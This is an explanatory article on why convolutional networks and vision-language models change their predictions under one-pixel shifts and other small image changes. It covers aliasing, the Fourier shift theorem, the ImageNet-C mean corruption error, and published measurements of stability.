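# Convolutional networks, small image transformations and the Fourier view of robustness

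## What do shifting an image and splitting it into frequencies mean?

Convolutional neural networks are machine-learning models that process an image by applying the same small pattern detectors at every position. For years they were the default tool for image classification, which assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. They are still widely used, although newer designs such as transformers have replaced them in some applications. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), Azulay and Weiss showed that moving a photograph by a single pixel can change the category that a trained network assigns to it. Engineers had commonly assumed that an object's exact position in the picture would not matter, because the detectors are the same everywhere.

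Research on this fragility uses two descriptions of an image. In one, the image is a grid of pixels that can move sideways or up and down. In the other, it is a sum of waves, from slow ones that make up broad patches of light and dark to rapid ones that make up fine detail. The wave description lets researchers study which waves a network relies on, and how its accuracy changes when noise, blur or fog disturbs them. The shift theorem connects the two descriptions.

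### Convolution, stride and pooling

A greyscale image is stored as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, often three pixels by three. The layer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds the products and writes the sum into an output grid called a feature map. It then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image. Training sets the weights, and the layer uses the same weights at every position, so each feature map records where one pattern occurs.

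For example, suppose a filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, and the row wraps round so that the last pixel's neighbour is the first. Applied to the row (0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1), the filter gives (0,1,0,−1,0,1,0,−1), with a 1 just before each rise in brightness and a −1 just before each fall. Networks usually follow a convolution with a nonlinear function, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero. Here that leaves (0,1,0,0,0,1,0,0), which marks the two rising edges. Deeper layers apply their filters to feature maps instead of pixels, so they respond to combinations of edges, then to textures and parts of objects.

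Keeping every map at full size takes a lot of computation, so most networks shrink them along the way. A layer's stride is the step between the positions at which it keeps an output. With a stride of two, it keeps every second value in each direction, and the map shrinks to a quarter of its size. Pooling layers, which usually have a stride as well, summarise small windows of a feature map by their largest value (max-pooling) or their mean (average pooling). Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, splits max-pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then discarding most of the results. For the row above and a window of two pixels, the maxima are (0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1), and keeping every second one leaves (0,1,0,1). Shifts begin to cause problems at the discarding step because of aliasing, in which fast detail reappears as false slow patterns.

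After the last convolutional layer, many networks apply global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean over all positions. A final layer turns these means into a score for each category, and the network predicts the category with the highest score.

### Invariance and equivariance

Write Shift(*X*) for an image *X* moved by some number of pixels, and *F* for a layer or a whole network. *F* is shift-equivariant if its output shifts along with the image:

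$$F(\mathrm{Shift}(X)) = \mathrm{Shift}(F(X))$$

It is shift-invariant if its output stays the same:

$$F(\mathrm{Shift}(X)) = F(X)$$

A classifier should be invariant to shifts, since a dog two pixels further left is still a dog. Convolution by itself is equivariant. If the example row moves one pixel to the right, it becomes (1,0,0,1,1,0,0,1), and the same filter and ReLU give (0,0,1,0,0,0,1,0), which is the old feature map moved one pixel to the right. Global average pooling then makes the output invariant, because a mean does not depend on the order of the values, and both maps average 2/8. Azulay and Weiss state the general result that a network with a stride of one in every layer and global pooling at the end gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, even if nothing similar appeared in the training data.

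The example uses a cyclic shift, in which pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. When a camera turns slightly, by contrast, a strip of the scene disappears on one side and a new strip appears on the other. Researchers imitate this by moving a crop window over a larger picture, which is called a realistic shift or crop shift. In his experiments, Zhang used crop shifts on larger photographs. On very small images he used cyclic shifts, so that any change in the output had to come from the network and not from content lost at the border. A guarantee for cyclic shifts does not automatically hold for realistic ones.

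The hope that shared filters would make recognition independent of position goes back to the neocognitron, a forerunner of today's convolutional networks (Fukushima, 1980, *Neocognitron*). Fukushima wanted to improve on his earlier network, which treated the same pattern in two places as two different patterns, and on the character-reading machines of the time, most of which needed each character's position normalised first. He alternated two kinds of cell. S-cells detect features, and all the S-cells in one sheet have the same input connections, shifted from cell to cell, which amounts to convolution. Each C-cell collects signals from a neighbourhood of S-cells and responds strongly if at least one of them does, so it stays active when the pattern shifts slightly. Fukushima simulated the network on a computer and reported that the last layer's response was "not affected by the pattern's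 position at all".

His design also reduced the number of cells from layer to layer, until a single C-cell per sheet covered the whole input. In modern terms, it used a stride, which the argument for invariance above does not account for. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) describes two misconceptions that have survived since: that convolutional networks are invariant to shifts, and that they are at least equivariant. Convolution and pooling are equivariant when applied at every position, apart from effects at the image border, but not in general when they use a stride.

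Data augmentation was a second reason to expect stable predictions. It alters the training images at random, so that the network learns from more variations than the collection contains. The standard alteration for photographs is the random crop. The training program picks a window of random size and position, resizes it to the dimensions that the network accepts (typically 224 by 224 pixels) and trains on the result. The network is then as likely to receive a given view as the same view moved by one pixel, so one would expect it to learn to give both the same label. This learned stability may be narrower than what the architecture was supposed to provide. Azulay and Weiss distinguish full invariance, which holds for any pattern, from partial invariance, which holds only for patterns that resemble the training images, and random crops encourage only the partial kind.

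### The Fourier transform and the shift theorem

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. For a row of *N* pixels *x*[0], …, *x*[*N*−1] it is

$$X[k] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n]\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}, \qquad k = 0, \dots, N-1$$

Each *X*[*k*] is a complex number that describes the wave completing *k* cycles across the row. Its length is the wave's amplitude, or strength, and its angle is the phase, which determines where the crests lie. An inverse transform adds the waves together and recovers the row exactly. The first value, *X*[0], is the sum of the pixels, so global average pooling keeps only the zero-frequency component of each feature map, as *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) points out.

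For the row (1,0,0,0), only the *n* = 0 term of the sum is nonzero, and it equals 1 for every *k*. Shifting the row to (0,1,0,0) makes *n* = 1 the only nonzero term, with value e^(−2πi*k*/4).

| Frequency *k* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X*[*k*] for (1,0,0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *X*[*k*] for (0,1,0,0) | 1 | −*i* | −1 | *i* |
| Amplitude, both rows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Phase of (1,0,0,0) | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
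| Phase of (0,1,0,0) | 0° | −90° | −180° | −270° |

The fastest wave that four pixels can represent is *k* = 2, which alternates between bright and dark. The *k* = 3 wave is the mirror image of *k* = 1 and varies equally fast. Both rows have amplitude 1 at all four frequencies. They differ only in phase, and the difference grows by 90 degrees with each step in *k*.

This is an instance of the shift theorem. A cyclic shift by *s* pixels replaces *x*[*n*] with *x*[*n*−*s*], and substituting *m* = *n*−*s* in the sum gives

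$$X_{\text{shifted}}[k] = e^{-2\pi i k s/N}\, X[k]$$

The factor in front has length 1, so every amplitude stays the same, while the phase changes in proportion to both the frequency and the size of the shift. *Fourier Transform Properties*, a chapter of a signal-processing textbook, explains that the phase change depends on frequency because moving a signal by one sample moves all of its waves by one sample, which is a small fraction of a cycle for a slow wave and half a cycle for the fastest. The same rule applies to images, where each wave has a horizontal and a vertical frequency.

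A classifier that used only the amplitudes would therefore be completely invariant to cyclic shifts, and Azulay and Weiss mention it as an example of full invariance. But it would lose much of the information about shape, because an edge forms where many waves rise together, which requires coordinated phases. The textbook chapter demonstrates this with a signal that has two sharp edges. Replacing its phases with random numbers makes the edges vanish, while randomizing only its amplitudes leaves them in place.

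Filtering means removing some of the frequencies. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) define low-pass filtering as transforming the image, setting every component outside a square around the lowest frequencies to zero, and transforming back. High-pass filtering does the same with a square around the highest frequencies. Removing only the fastest wave, (¼, −¼, ¼, −¼), from the row (1,0,0,0) leaves (¾, ¼, −¼, ¼), a smoother bump. A low-pass filtered photograph looks blurred, whereas a high-pass filtered one keeps outlines and fine texture but loses its broad areas of light and shade.

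Photographs of ordinary scenes hold most of their energy in the low frequencies. *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* reports that their amplitude falls roughly in inverse proportion to spatial frequency, and that medical images depart from this pattern. *Nature in motion* gives the relation as 1/*f*^α, where α typically lies between 0.8 and 1.6 and averages about 1.2. At that average, a wave with ten times the frequency has about one sixteenth of the amplitude and, since energy is amplitude squared, about 1/250 of the energy. High-frequency waves outnumber low-frequency ones in a two-dimensional image, which makes up for part of the drop. "High" and "low" are therefore relative terms in this field. Yin and colleagues count random pixel noise as a high-frequency disturbance because its energy, though spread evenly across all frequencies, is concentrated much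 less in the low frequencies than that of natural images.

### The benchmarks and the mean corruption error

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of labelled images. The version of ImageNet that researchers use for classification has about 1.2 million training and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 categories. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories. Experiments on CIFAR-10 take much less computation, but their results do not always hold on ImageNet.

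Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built corrupted versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, called ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. ImageNet-C applies fifteen types of corruption to the validation images, each at five levels of severity. There are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness) and four digital effects (changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). The images are only for testing, because a network trained on the same corruptions would look more robust than it is.

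Some corruptions are harder than others, and fog hides an object more often than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's error by that of AlexNet, an early convolutional network from 2012. If *E*(*s*,*c*) is the share of images that the network misclassifies under corruption *c* at severity *s*, its corruption error (CE) and mean corruption error (mCE) are

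$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c$$

A lower score is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. ResNet-50, a widely used network of 50 layers, has a corruption error of 80% for Gaussian noise and 57% for brightness. If these were the only two corruptions, its mCE would be (80 + 57)/2 = 68.5%. Its actual mCE, over all fifteen corruptions, is 76.7%.

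That figure somewhat overstates ResNet-50's robustness, because the network also makes fewer errors than AlexNet on undamaged images (23.9% against 43.5%), and a better classifier will tend to do better on damaged images too. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed a relative mCE, which first subtracts each network's error on clean images and so measures how much the corruption adds to its error. On this measure ResNet-50 scored 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet. The larger ResNeXt-101 improved on both measures, with an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%. Comparisons between papers also need some care, because research groups have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes.

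Common corruptions test a network's average behaviour on images damaged in ways that don't depend on the network. A separate line of research looks for the worst case. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, found by searching for one that makes a particular network err. Adversarial training is training on images changed in this way, and Yin and colleagues treat it as a form of data augmentation.

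## How often does a tiny change to an image change the prediction?

Average and worst-case behaviour can differ for shifts too. A network may keep its answer under almost every small shift of a photograph but change it under one. Published failure rates for one-pixel shifts range from less than 1% to more than 50%, depending on the network, on whether the researchers pick the shift at random or search for a harmful one, and on what they count as a changed output.

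### One-pixel changes to ImageNet photographs

Azulay and Weiss tested whether the striking examples in earlier reports were typical. They downloaded six trained networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2 from Keras, and VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 from PyTorch. The Keras and PyTorch versions of VGG16 and ResNet50 have separately trained weights. Each network classified 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs before and after a change of one pixel.

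Photographs come in many sizes and must fit the network's input, so there are several ways to shift or resize them by one pixel. Azulay and Weiss used four protocols. In the crop protocol, they took a random crop, as in training, and then a second one with the window moved one pixel diagonally. In the embedding protocol, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it at a random spot on a black 224-by-224-pixel canvas, and then moved it by one pixel. The inpainting protocol was the same, except that they filled the background with weighted averages of nearby picture pixels instead of black. In the rescaling protocol, they kept the small picture in place on the black canvas and changed its size by one pixel, for example from 100 by 100 to 101 by 101. In all four, a person cannot see the difference between the two images.

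The table gives the share of photographs for which the network's top category changed.

| Network | Crop, PyTorch | Crop, Keras | Black embedding, PyTorch | Black embedding, Keras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 6.2% | 5% | 18% | 11% |
| ResNet50 | 6.1% | 14% | 20% | 29% |
| DenseNet121 | 6.8% | – | 19% | – |

Each network was tested on 1,000 photographs, so a gap of one percentage point could be chance. The gap between the two versions of ResNet50 is much too large to be chance, so the rate depends on a network's training as well as its architecture.

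If a network gives two categories almost equal probability, a tiny change to the image can swap them, so a change of category may be trivial. Azulay and Weiss therefore also measured how far the probability of the original top category moved, averaged over all photographs. For ResNet50, it moved by 4 to 6 percentage points under cropping and by about 9 under black embedding. These averages include the many photographs whose category stayed the same, so near-ties cannot explain all of the changes.

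In these experiments, the program applied one fixed change to every photograph without searching for a harmful shift. This makes a rate of nearly 30% more surprising than it would be for adversarial perturbations.

The highest rates come from the embedding procedure, which Azulay and Weiss devised for the test. They acknowledge that the networks had not trained on small pictures surrounded by black, but reply that the results still rule out full invariance, which would have to hold for unfamiliar patterns too. They are right, but with this reply they concede that the 30% rate is weak evidence about ordinary photographs, for which partial invariance would be enough. In the crop tests, 5 to 14% of predictions changed. These results are better evidence about ordinary photographs because the test images come from the same procedure as the training images.

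### Larger shifts and rotations

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed bigger movements and measured accuracy rather than how often the predicted label changed. They shifted images by up to about 10% of their width and height, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet, rotated them by up to 30 degrees, and filled the gaps with black pixels. In one test, they moved each image once at random. In the other, a grid test, they tried all 775 combinations of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly.

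| Movement | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, worst on grid | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, worst on grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 92.6% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Shift only | 88.5% | 66.2% | 73.2% | 60.4% |
| Rotation only | 75.4% | 24.7% | 67.9% | 45.0% |
| Both | 60.9% | 2.8% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

A random shift lowers the accuracy of the ImageNet network, a ResNet-50, by less than three points, but the worst of 25 shifts lowers it by more than fifteen. Rotations reduce accuracy more than shifts do on both datasets. Harmful movements are also easy to find without knowing the network's weights. Trying ten random combinations of shift and rotation and keeping the worst is enough to reduce ImageNet accuracy to 47.8%.

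The usual way to find adversarial perturbations, following the gradient, works poorly for shifts and rotations. The gradient is the direction in which a small step increases the network's error fastest. When Engstrom and colleagues used it to choose the shift and angle, ImageNet accuracy fell only to 63.1%, compared with 31.4% for the grid search. They plotted the error against shift and angle and found many small peaks, where a gradient search gets stuck. Gradient search can therefore make a network look much more stable under shifts than it is.

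Shifting an image pushes part of it out of the frame, so the lost content might explain the errors. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border to each image, wide enough that nothing left the frame, and trained new networks on these padded images. On ImageNet, the new network was more fragile than the original. Its accuracy fell from 73.6% to 28.0% under the worst shift. When they added random shifts and rotations to the training, accuracy under the worst shift rose only to 45.3%.

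These networks were still fragile even though their training images included black borders, so the objection that the embedding protocol adds an unfamiliar border cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison is loose, however, because the shifts went up to 24 pixels rather than just one.

Without padding, adding random shifts and rotations to the training raised accuracy under the worst combined movement from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it raised that accuracy only from 31.4% to 32.9%, and accuracy on unmoved images dropped by ten points. Engstrom and colleagues did better on ImageNet by drawing ten random movements of each training image and training on the one with the largest error. This gave 52.8% accuracy in the worst case without lowering accuracy on unmoved images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training against small changes in pixel values lowered accuracy under the worst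 shift from 66.2% to 59.0%.

### Two measures of stability

The studies so far mix two questions: how often a random shift changes the output, and how often some allowed shift does. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, separate them with two formulas. Let *T*(*I*,Δ) be the image *I* shifted by Δ, and let *f* be the network's output. The bracket **1**{…} equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and 𝔼 denotes an average. Then

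$$\text{shift consistency} = \mathbb{E}_{I,\Delta}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{f(I)=f(T(I,\Delta))\}\Big]$$

$$\text{worst-case shift robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\min_{\Delta}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(I)=f(T(I,\Delta))\}\Big]$$

The first formula averages over images and over random allowed shifts. The second averages over images only, and the minimum makes an image count as 0 if any allowed shift changes the output. Neither formula uses the correct label, so a network that gives each image the same wrong label under every allowed shift gets a perfect score.

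For example, shifting 100 images by one pixel in each of eight directions, including the diagonals, gives 800 shifted images. If the predicted label never changes for 92 of the original images and changes under exactly one shift for each of the other eight, then 8 of the 800 shifted images have a new label. The shift consistency is therefore 99%, while the worst-case shift robustness is 92%. Worst-case robustness can never exceed consistency, and it cannot rise when more shifts are added to the allowed set.

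Azulay and Weiss measured how often a one-pixel shift changed a network's top category, which is one minus the shift consistency for that shift. The network that changed its top category for 6.1% of crops therefore had a consistency of 93.9%.

### Newer image models under realistic shifts

Shifman and Weiss applied both measures to networks that were current in 2024. They tested a small version (T) and a large version (L) of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. They also tested OpenCLIP, which was trained on about two billion captioned images, and DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and computes how they relate to one another. To make the shifts realistic, they resized each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, cut out a window of 224 by 224 and moved the window. They kept only photographs in which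 the labelled object stays fully visible in every window, so a changed prediction cannot come from a cut-off object.

Shifman and Weiss counted changes in both the predicted label and the network's representation, the list of several hundred to about two thousand numbers that it computes before the final classification. Other programs often use this list directly, for example to search for similar pictures. Because any shift alters the numbers a little, Shifman and Weiss used the list to find the most similar photograph among 1,300 others of the same category, and counted a change whenever a different photograph ranked first.

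The table shows how often each output survived a one-pixel shift.

| Model | Accuracy | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Retrieved image, random shift | Retrieved image, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.74% | 94.50% | 86.45% | 75.96% | 46.33% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.29% | 96.10% | 89.79% | 83.09% | 59.16% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.47% | 97.92% | 94.35% | 86.33% | 65.58% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.33% | 94.44% | 85.37% | 81.98% | 57.01% |
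| DINOv2 | 84.11% | 97.60% | 93.45% | 84.77% | 62.42% |

Shifman and Weiss write in their abstract that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation for about 40% of test images in leading models. That figure comes from the last column, which gives the share of images for which the worst one-pixel shift changes the retrieved photograph. The share is 38% for DINOv2 and 43% for OpenCLIP. It is not the rate at which predictions change. DINOv2's predicted label stayed the same for 93.45% of images under the worst one-pixel shift and for 97.60% under a random one.

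The retrieval test is strict because all 1,300 candidates belong to the same category. A picture of a golf ball may have several almost equally close matches, so a very small change in the representation can put a different one first. This matters for an image search, which should return stable results, but less for a classifier, which would label all of them golf balls. Shifman and Weiss chose the test because a stable representation guarantees stable results in every task built on it, which stable labels in a single task can't do.

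The label columns show that some newer networks are more stable than the first ones measured. A random one-pixel shift changed ResNet-50's label 5.5% of the time, close to the 6.1% that Azulay and Weiss found for the PyTorch version. The rate was 2.4% for DINOv2 and 2.1% for ConvNeXt-L. Part of this gain may come from better accuracy, since a more accurate network is uncertain about fewer photographs. But DINOv2's error rate is only about a third lower than ResNet-50's, so stability improved by more than accuracy did. OpenCLIP is no more stable than ResNet-50 despite its enormous training set, though the comparison is not quite fair, because Shifman and Weiss computed its accuracy by comparing images with labelled neighbours rather than using a trained final layer.

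The gap between average and worst-case robustness widens with larger shifts. At a shift size of nine pixels, DINOv2 kept its label under 95.87% of random shifts, but its worst-case robustness fell to 84.16%. Excluding models with Shifman and Weiss's crop-selection method added, the most stable model was an alias-free network designed to be exactly invariant to cyclic shifts. It kept its label for 99.05% of images under a random realistic one-pixel shift and for 97.28% under the worst one. Its accuracy was 74.91%.

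### Models that answer questions about images

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, now do many tasks that once required a special classifier. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested whether these models' answers stay the same under changes that don't affect the content. When asked whether an image contained two monarch butterflies, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer from yes to no after a two-pixel cyclic shift. The model's probability for its answer varied widely from shift to shift, so the answer did not change merely because the two options were almost equally likely.

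The main test used eight shifted copies of each image, made by moving it cyclically 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels to the left or right. The questions came from NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two images that require different answers, so a model cannot succeed by guessing from the text. On the first 560 images, GPT-4o changed 8% of its answers, and at least one of the eight shifts changed its answer for 19% of the images. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed 7% of its answers, with at least one change for 17% of the images. Five open models, tested on the whole benchmark, changed between 4% and 8% of their answers, with at least one change for 11% to 24% of the images.

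These percentages are not comparable with those for one-pixel shifts of ImageNet photographs, because the shifts are larger, the questions are deliberately difficult, and a cyclic shift creates a seam where opposite edges of the original image meet. The two commercial models are also old. The version of GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and both models have long had newer successors.

The hosted commercial models may also give different answers to the same question about the same image, and such changes would look exactly like an effect of the shift. Rosenfeld and colleagues turned off random sampling, the step in which a model draws each next word by chance, but they do not report a second run on the unchanged images to check for this. The check matters because GPT-4o changed 8% of its answers after shifts and the same share after padding or cropping, slight shrinking with or without padding,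 and rotations of 30 degrees, even though such a rotation alters an image far more than a shift of a few pixels. Equal rates would be expected if a certain share of borderline answers varied between requests whatever happened to the image. The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini are therefore best read as upper estimates of the shifts' effect.

Results from open models show that the effect does not depend on such randomness. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, February 2026) computed the probability that a model assigns to each option of a multiple-choice question and took the most probable option as the model's answer, instead of having the model write one. Under cyclic shifts, Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, changed 6.2% of its answers, and at least one shift changed the answer for 16.8% of images. Both numbers are close to those of Rosenfeld and colleagues,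 although the questions came from a different benchmark, SEED-Bench.

The changes are concentrated in a minority of questions. If GPT-4o's 8% of changed answers had been spread evenly and independently, eight shifts would have changed the answer for about half of the images instead of 19%. The rate also depends on the kind of question. On SEED-Bench, shifts changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer on 31% of images when it had to count objects, but on 14% when it had to describe the scene as a whole. Unstable answers are also less often correct. On NaturalBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of all questions correctly, and 88% of those on which none of the visual changes altered its answer.

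Accuracy alone would hide most of these changes. Among the 27,944 shifted images that Wani and colleagues examined, the shift turned a right answer into a wrong one 694 times and a wrong answer into a right one 618 times. That is more than 1,300 changes, but because they nearly cancelled out, overall accuracy fell by only about 0.3 percentage points.

Wani and colleagues focused on changes that leave the answer intact. They measured how far a model's internal representation moves when the image changes, and compared this with the typical distance between the representations of two unrelated images. Text written across the image, such as an instruction to choose a certain option, moved Qwen3-VL-2B's representation by 78% of that distance on average. Shifting the image moved it by only 4%. The large hidden instability they describe therefore comes from written text, not shifts. A small movement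 of the representation can still change the result when the alternatives are close together, as in the retrieval test with 1,300 similar photographs.

Larger models were not more stable in this study. Gemma-3-12B was more accurate than Gemma-3-4B, but at least one of the tested changes altered its answer for 67% of images, against 47% for the smaller model. The two LLaVA-OneVision models show the same pattern, with 26% for the larger and 20% for the smaller. These totals combine shifts with rotations, text overlays and other changes, so they do not show how model size affects stability under shifts alone. Among the image classifiers of Shifman and Weiss, the larger ConvNeXt was more stable than the smaller one.

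*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) suggests that geometric changes remain a weak point. It tested eleven open vision-language models on 49 kinds of image change, though small shifts were not a separate category. On MMBench, a benchmark of questions that mostly require looking at the image, strong darkening lowered average accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, while a mild imitation of frosted glass, which displaces pixels locally and is much harder to notice, lowered it by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and geometric distortion at higher strengths. For a typical model, however, between 65% and 90% of mild changes lowered accuracy by at most one point. These figures measure accuracy, so answers that changed from wrong to right offset those that changed from right to wrong.

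Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, tested commercial models of 2026 on a different small change, an exposure shift that makes the picture slightly lighter or darker. They used questions from M3CoT, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning about images. GPT-5.5 answered 93.2% of the questions correctly on the original images, and 9.6% of its final answers changed when the exposure did. Claude Opus 4.8 was nearly as accurate, at 91.8%, but 21.7% of its answers changed. If both percentages refer to the same questions, at least 13.5% of its answers went from right to wrong, because only 8.2% were wrong on the original images. The answers of two open models changed far more often, on 47.6% of questions for Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% for Gemma-3-12B.

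Changing the exposure does not move anything in the image, so these rates cannot replace a shift test. Randomness is also a greater concern here, because a model that reasons at length before it answers has many more places where chance could change its wording. Jung and colleagues traced how a difference in wording grows in the two open models. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B produced identical text for both versions of an image until it wrote "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other, and it ended with different predictions of what a robot would do next. The texts tend to diverge where the two most likely next words have similar probabilities. These probabilities were less than 0.3 apart at 93.0% of the points where the next word differed, compared with 11.7% of the points where it stayed the same.

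## Why do convolutional layers not make a network indifferent to shifts?

A convolutional network is exactly invariant to cyclic shifts if every layer has a stride of one and the network ends in global pooling. Networks in common use depart from this design by discarding most of their feature-map values and filling in pixel values beyond the image border, and some also end in layers with separate weights for each position. Vision transformers have similar problems in a different form.

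### What a stride of two breaks

Write *r*(*x*) for the value of a feature map at position *x*. With a stride of one in every layer, a cyclic shift of the image by *δ* pixels only reorders these values, so the sum that global pooling computes stays the same:

$$\sum_x r(x-\delta) = \sum_x r(x)$$

The argument holds for any filter weights and any nonlinear function, as long as both are the same at every position. Azulay and Weiss confirmed this with two small networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both were about 80% accurate, but only the one without subsampling was perfectly stable when small pictures moved across a black canvas. For larger photographs, a network without subsampling needs too much computation to be practical.

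Suppose a feature map is the single row (1,0,0,0), because a filter's pattern occurs at position 0. Moving the image one pixel to the right gives (0,1,0,0). A layer with a stride of two keeps only positions 0 and 2, which leaves (1,0) before the shift and (0,0) after it. The sums are 1 and 0, so the pattern has disappeared from the output. Moving the image one more pixel gives (0,0,1,0). The layer then keeps (0,1), and the sum is 1 again. In general, the sum is certain to stay the same only if the shift is a multiple of the stride.

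The strides of successive layers multiply. Azulay and Weiss put the combined stride of InceptionResNetV2 at 60 in each direction, so they expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

Signal-processing researchers knew of this problem long before it came up in image classifiers. Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues (1992), in *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms*, studied wavelet transforms, which also filter a signal and then subsample it. When they took a signal whose transform had only one nonzero value and shifted it by one sample, its energy spread over many values in several frequency bands. They concluded that a system built on convolution and subsampling cannot be literally invariant to shifts, except those that are multiples of all its subsampling factors.

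The same periodic pattern appears in trained networks. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) trained simple networks to recognise handwritten digits, with pooling windows of two, three or four pixels followed by global average pooling. Accuracy peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the window size and dropped in between. In *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, Lee, Yang and Wang (2020) found a similar pattern in larger networks. They moved cut-out objects to every position on a white canvas and measured how similar the network's outputs were. The similarities for AlexNet, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 formed a grid when plotted by position.

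### Aliasing and the sampling theorem

The sampling theorem states when discarding values loses no information. Samples taken every *s* pixels determine a signal completely if every wave in it takes more than 2*s* pixels to complete a cycle. This limit corresponds to half the sampling rate and is called the Nyquist frequency. A wave above this frequency has the same values at the sampled positions as some slower wave, so the two are indistinguishable after sampling, an effect called aliasing.

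In a row of four pixels, the fastest wave is (¼,−¼,¼,−¼). At positions 0 and 2, which the layer keeps, its values are (¼,¼), the same as those of a constant brightness of ¼. This explains the sums of 1 and 0 above. The row (1,0,0,0) is the sum of a constant (¼,¼,¼,¼), a slower wave (½,0,−½,0) and the fastest wave. At the kept positions, these parts add up to ½, 0 and ½, which gives 1. Shifting the row by one pixel moves the fastest wave by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The parts then contribute ½, 0 and −½, which gives 0. Without the fastest wave, the sum would be ½ in both cases.

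The general formula follows from the inverse Fourier transform. If *R*[*k*] is the transform of a row of *N* values and the stride *s* divides *N*, the sum over the sampled positions *x*ᵢ is

$$\sum_i r(x_i) = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{m=0}^{s-1} R\!\left[\frac{mN}{s}\right]$$

The term *R*[0] is the sum over all positions, so a shift cannot change it. The other terms come from waves that become constant when sampled. By the shift theorem, every shift changes the phases of these terms, which changes the pooled value.

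Azulay and Weiss use a condition that rules this out, which they take from Simoncelli and colleagues. A subsampled feature map is shiftable if linear interpolation can recover its values at all positions from the ones that the layer kept:

$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x-x_i)\,r(x_i)$$

Here *B* is a fixed interpolation function. By the sampling theorem, this is possible if the map contains only waves below the Nyquist frequency. Global pooling over the sampled positions is then invariant, because summing both sides over all *x* gives

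$$\sum_x r(x) = \sum_i r(x_i)\sum_x B(x-x_i) = K\sum_i r(x_i)$$

Moving *B* does not change its total, so the inner sum *K* is the same for every sample. The sampled sum is therefore a fixed fraction of the full sum, which a shift does not change. The shifted map is also shiftable, because a shift does not change the amplitude of any wave.

Azulay and Weiss extend the result to images whose parts move by different amounts, such as when an animal turns its head. The result still holds if each feature and the area of the image that influences it lie within a part that moves as a whole.

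Whether a map is shiftable depends on how sharply its detector responds. A detector that responds only when an eye is exactly at the centre of its window produces an isolated peak, which contains many fast waves. One that also responds, more weakly, to an eye slightly off centre produces a broad bump, which survives subsampling much better. When Azulay and Weiss moved an object through an image, the responses in VGG16's last feature maps were blurred, and their total stayed roughly constant. Two newer networks had sharper responses, and a feature in their last layers could respond strongly to the object at one position and not at all at another.

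### Why blurring first is not a guarantee

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before subsampling. If the layer first replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, the example rows become (½,¼,0,¼) and (¼,½,¼,0), and the values kept from each row now add up to ½.

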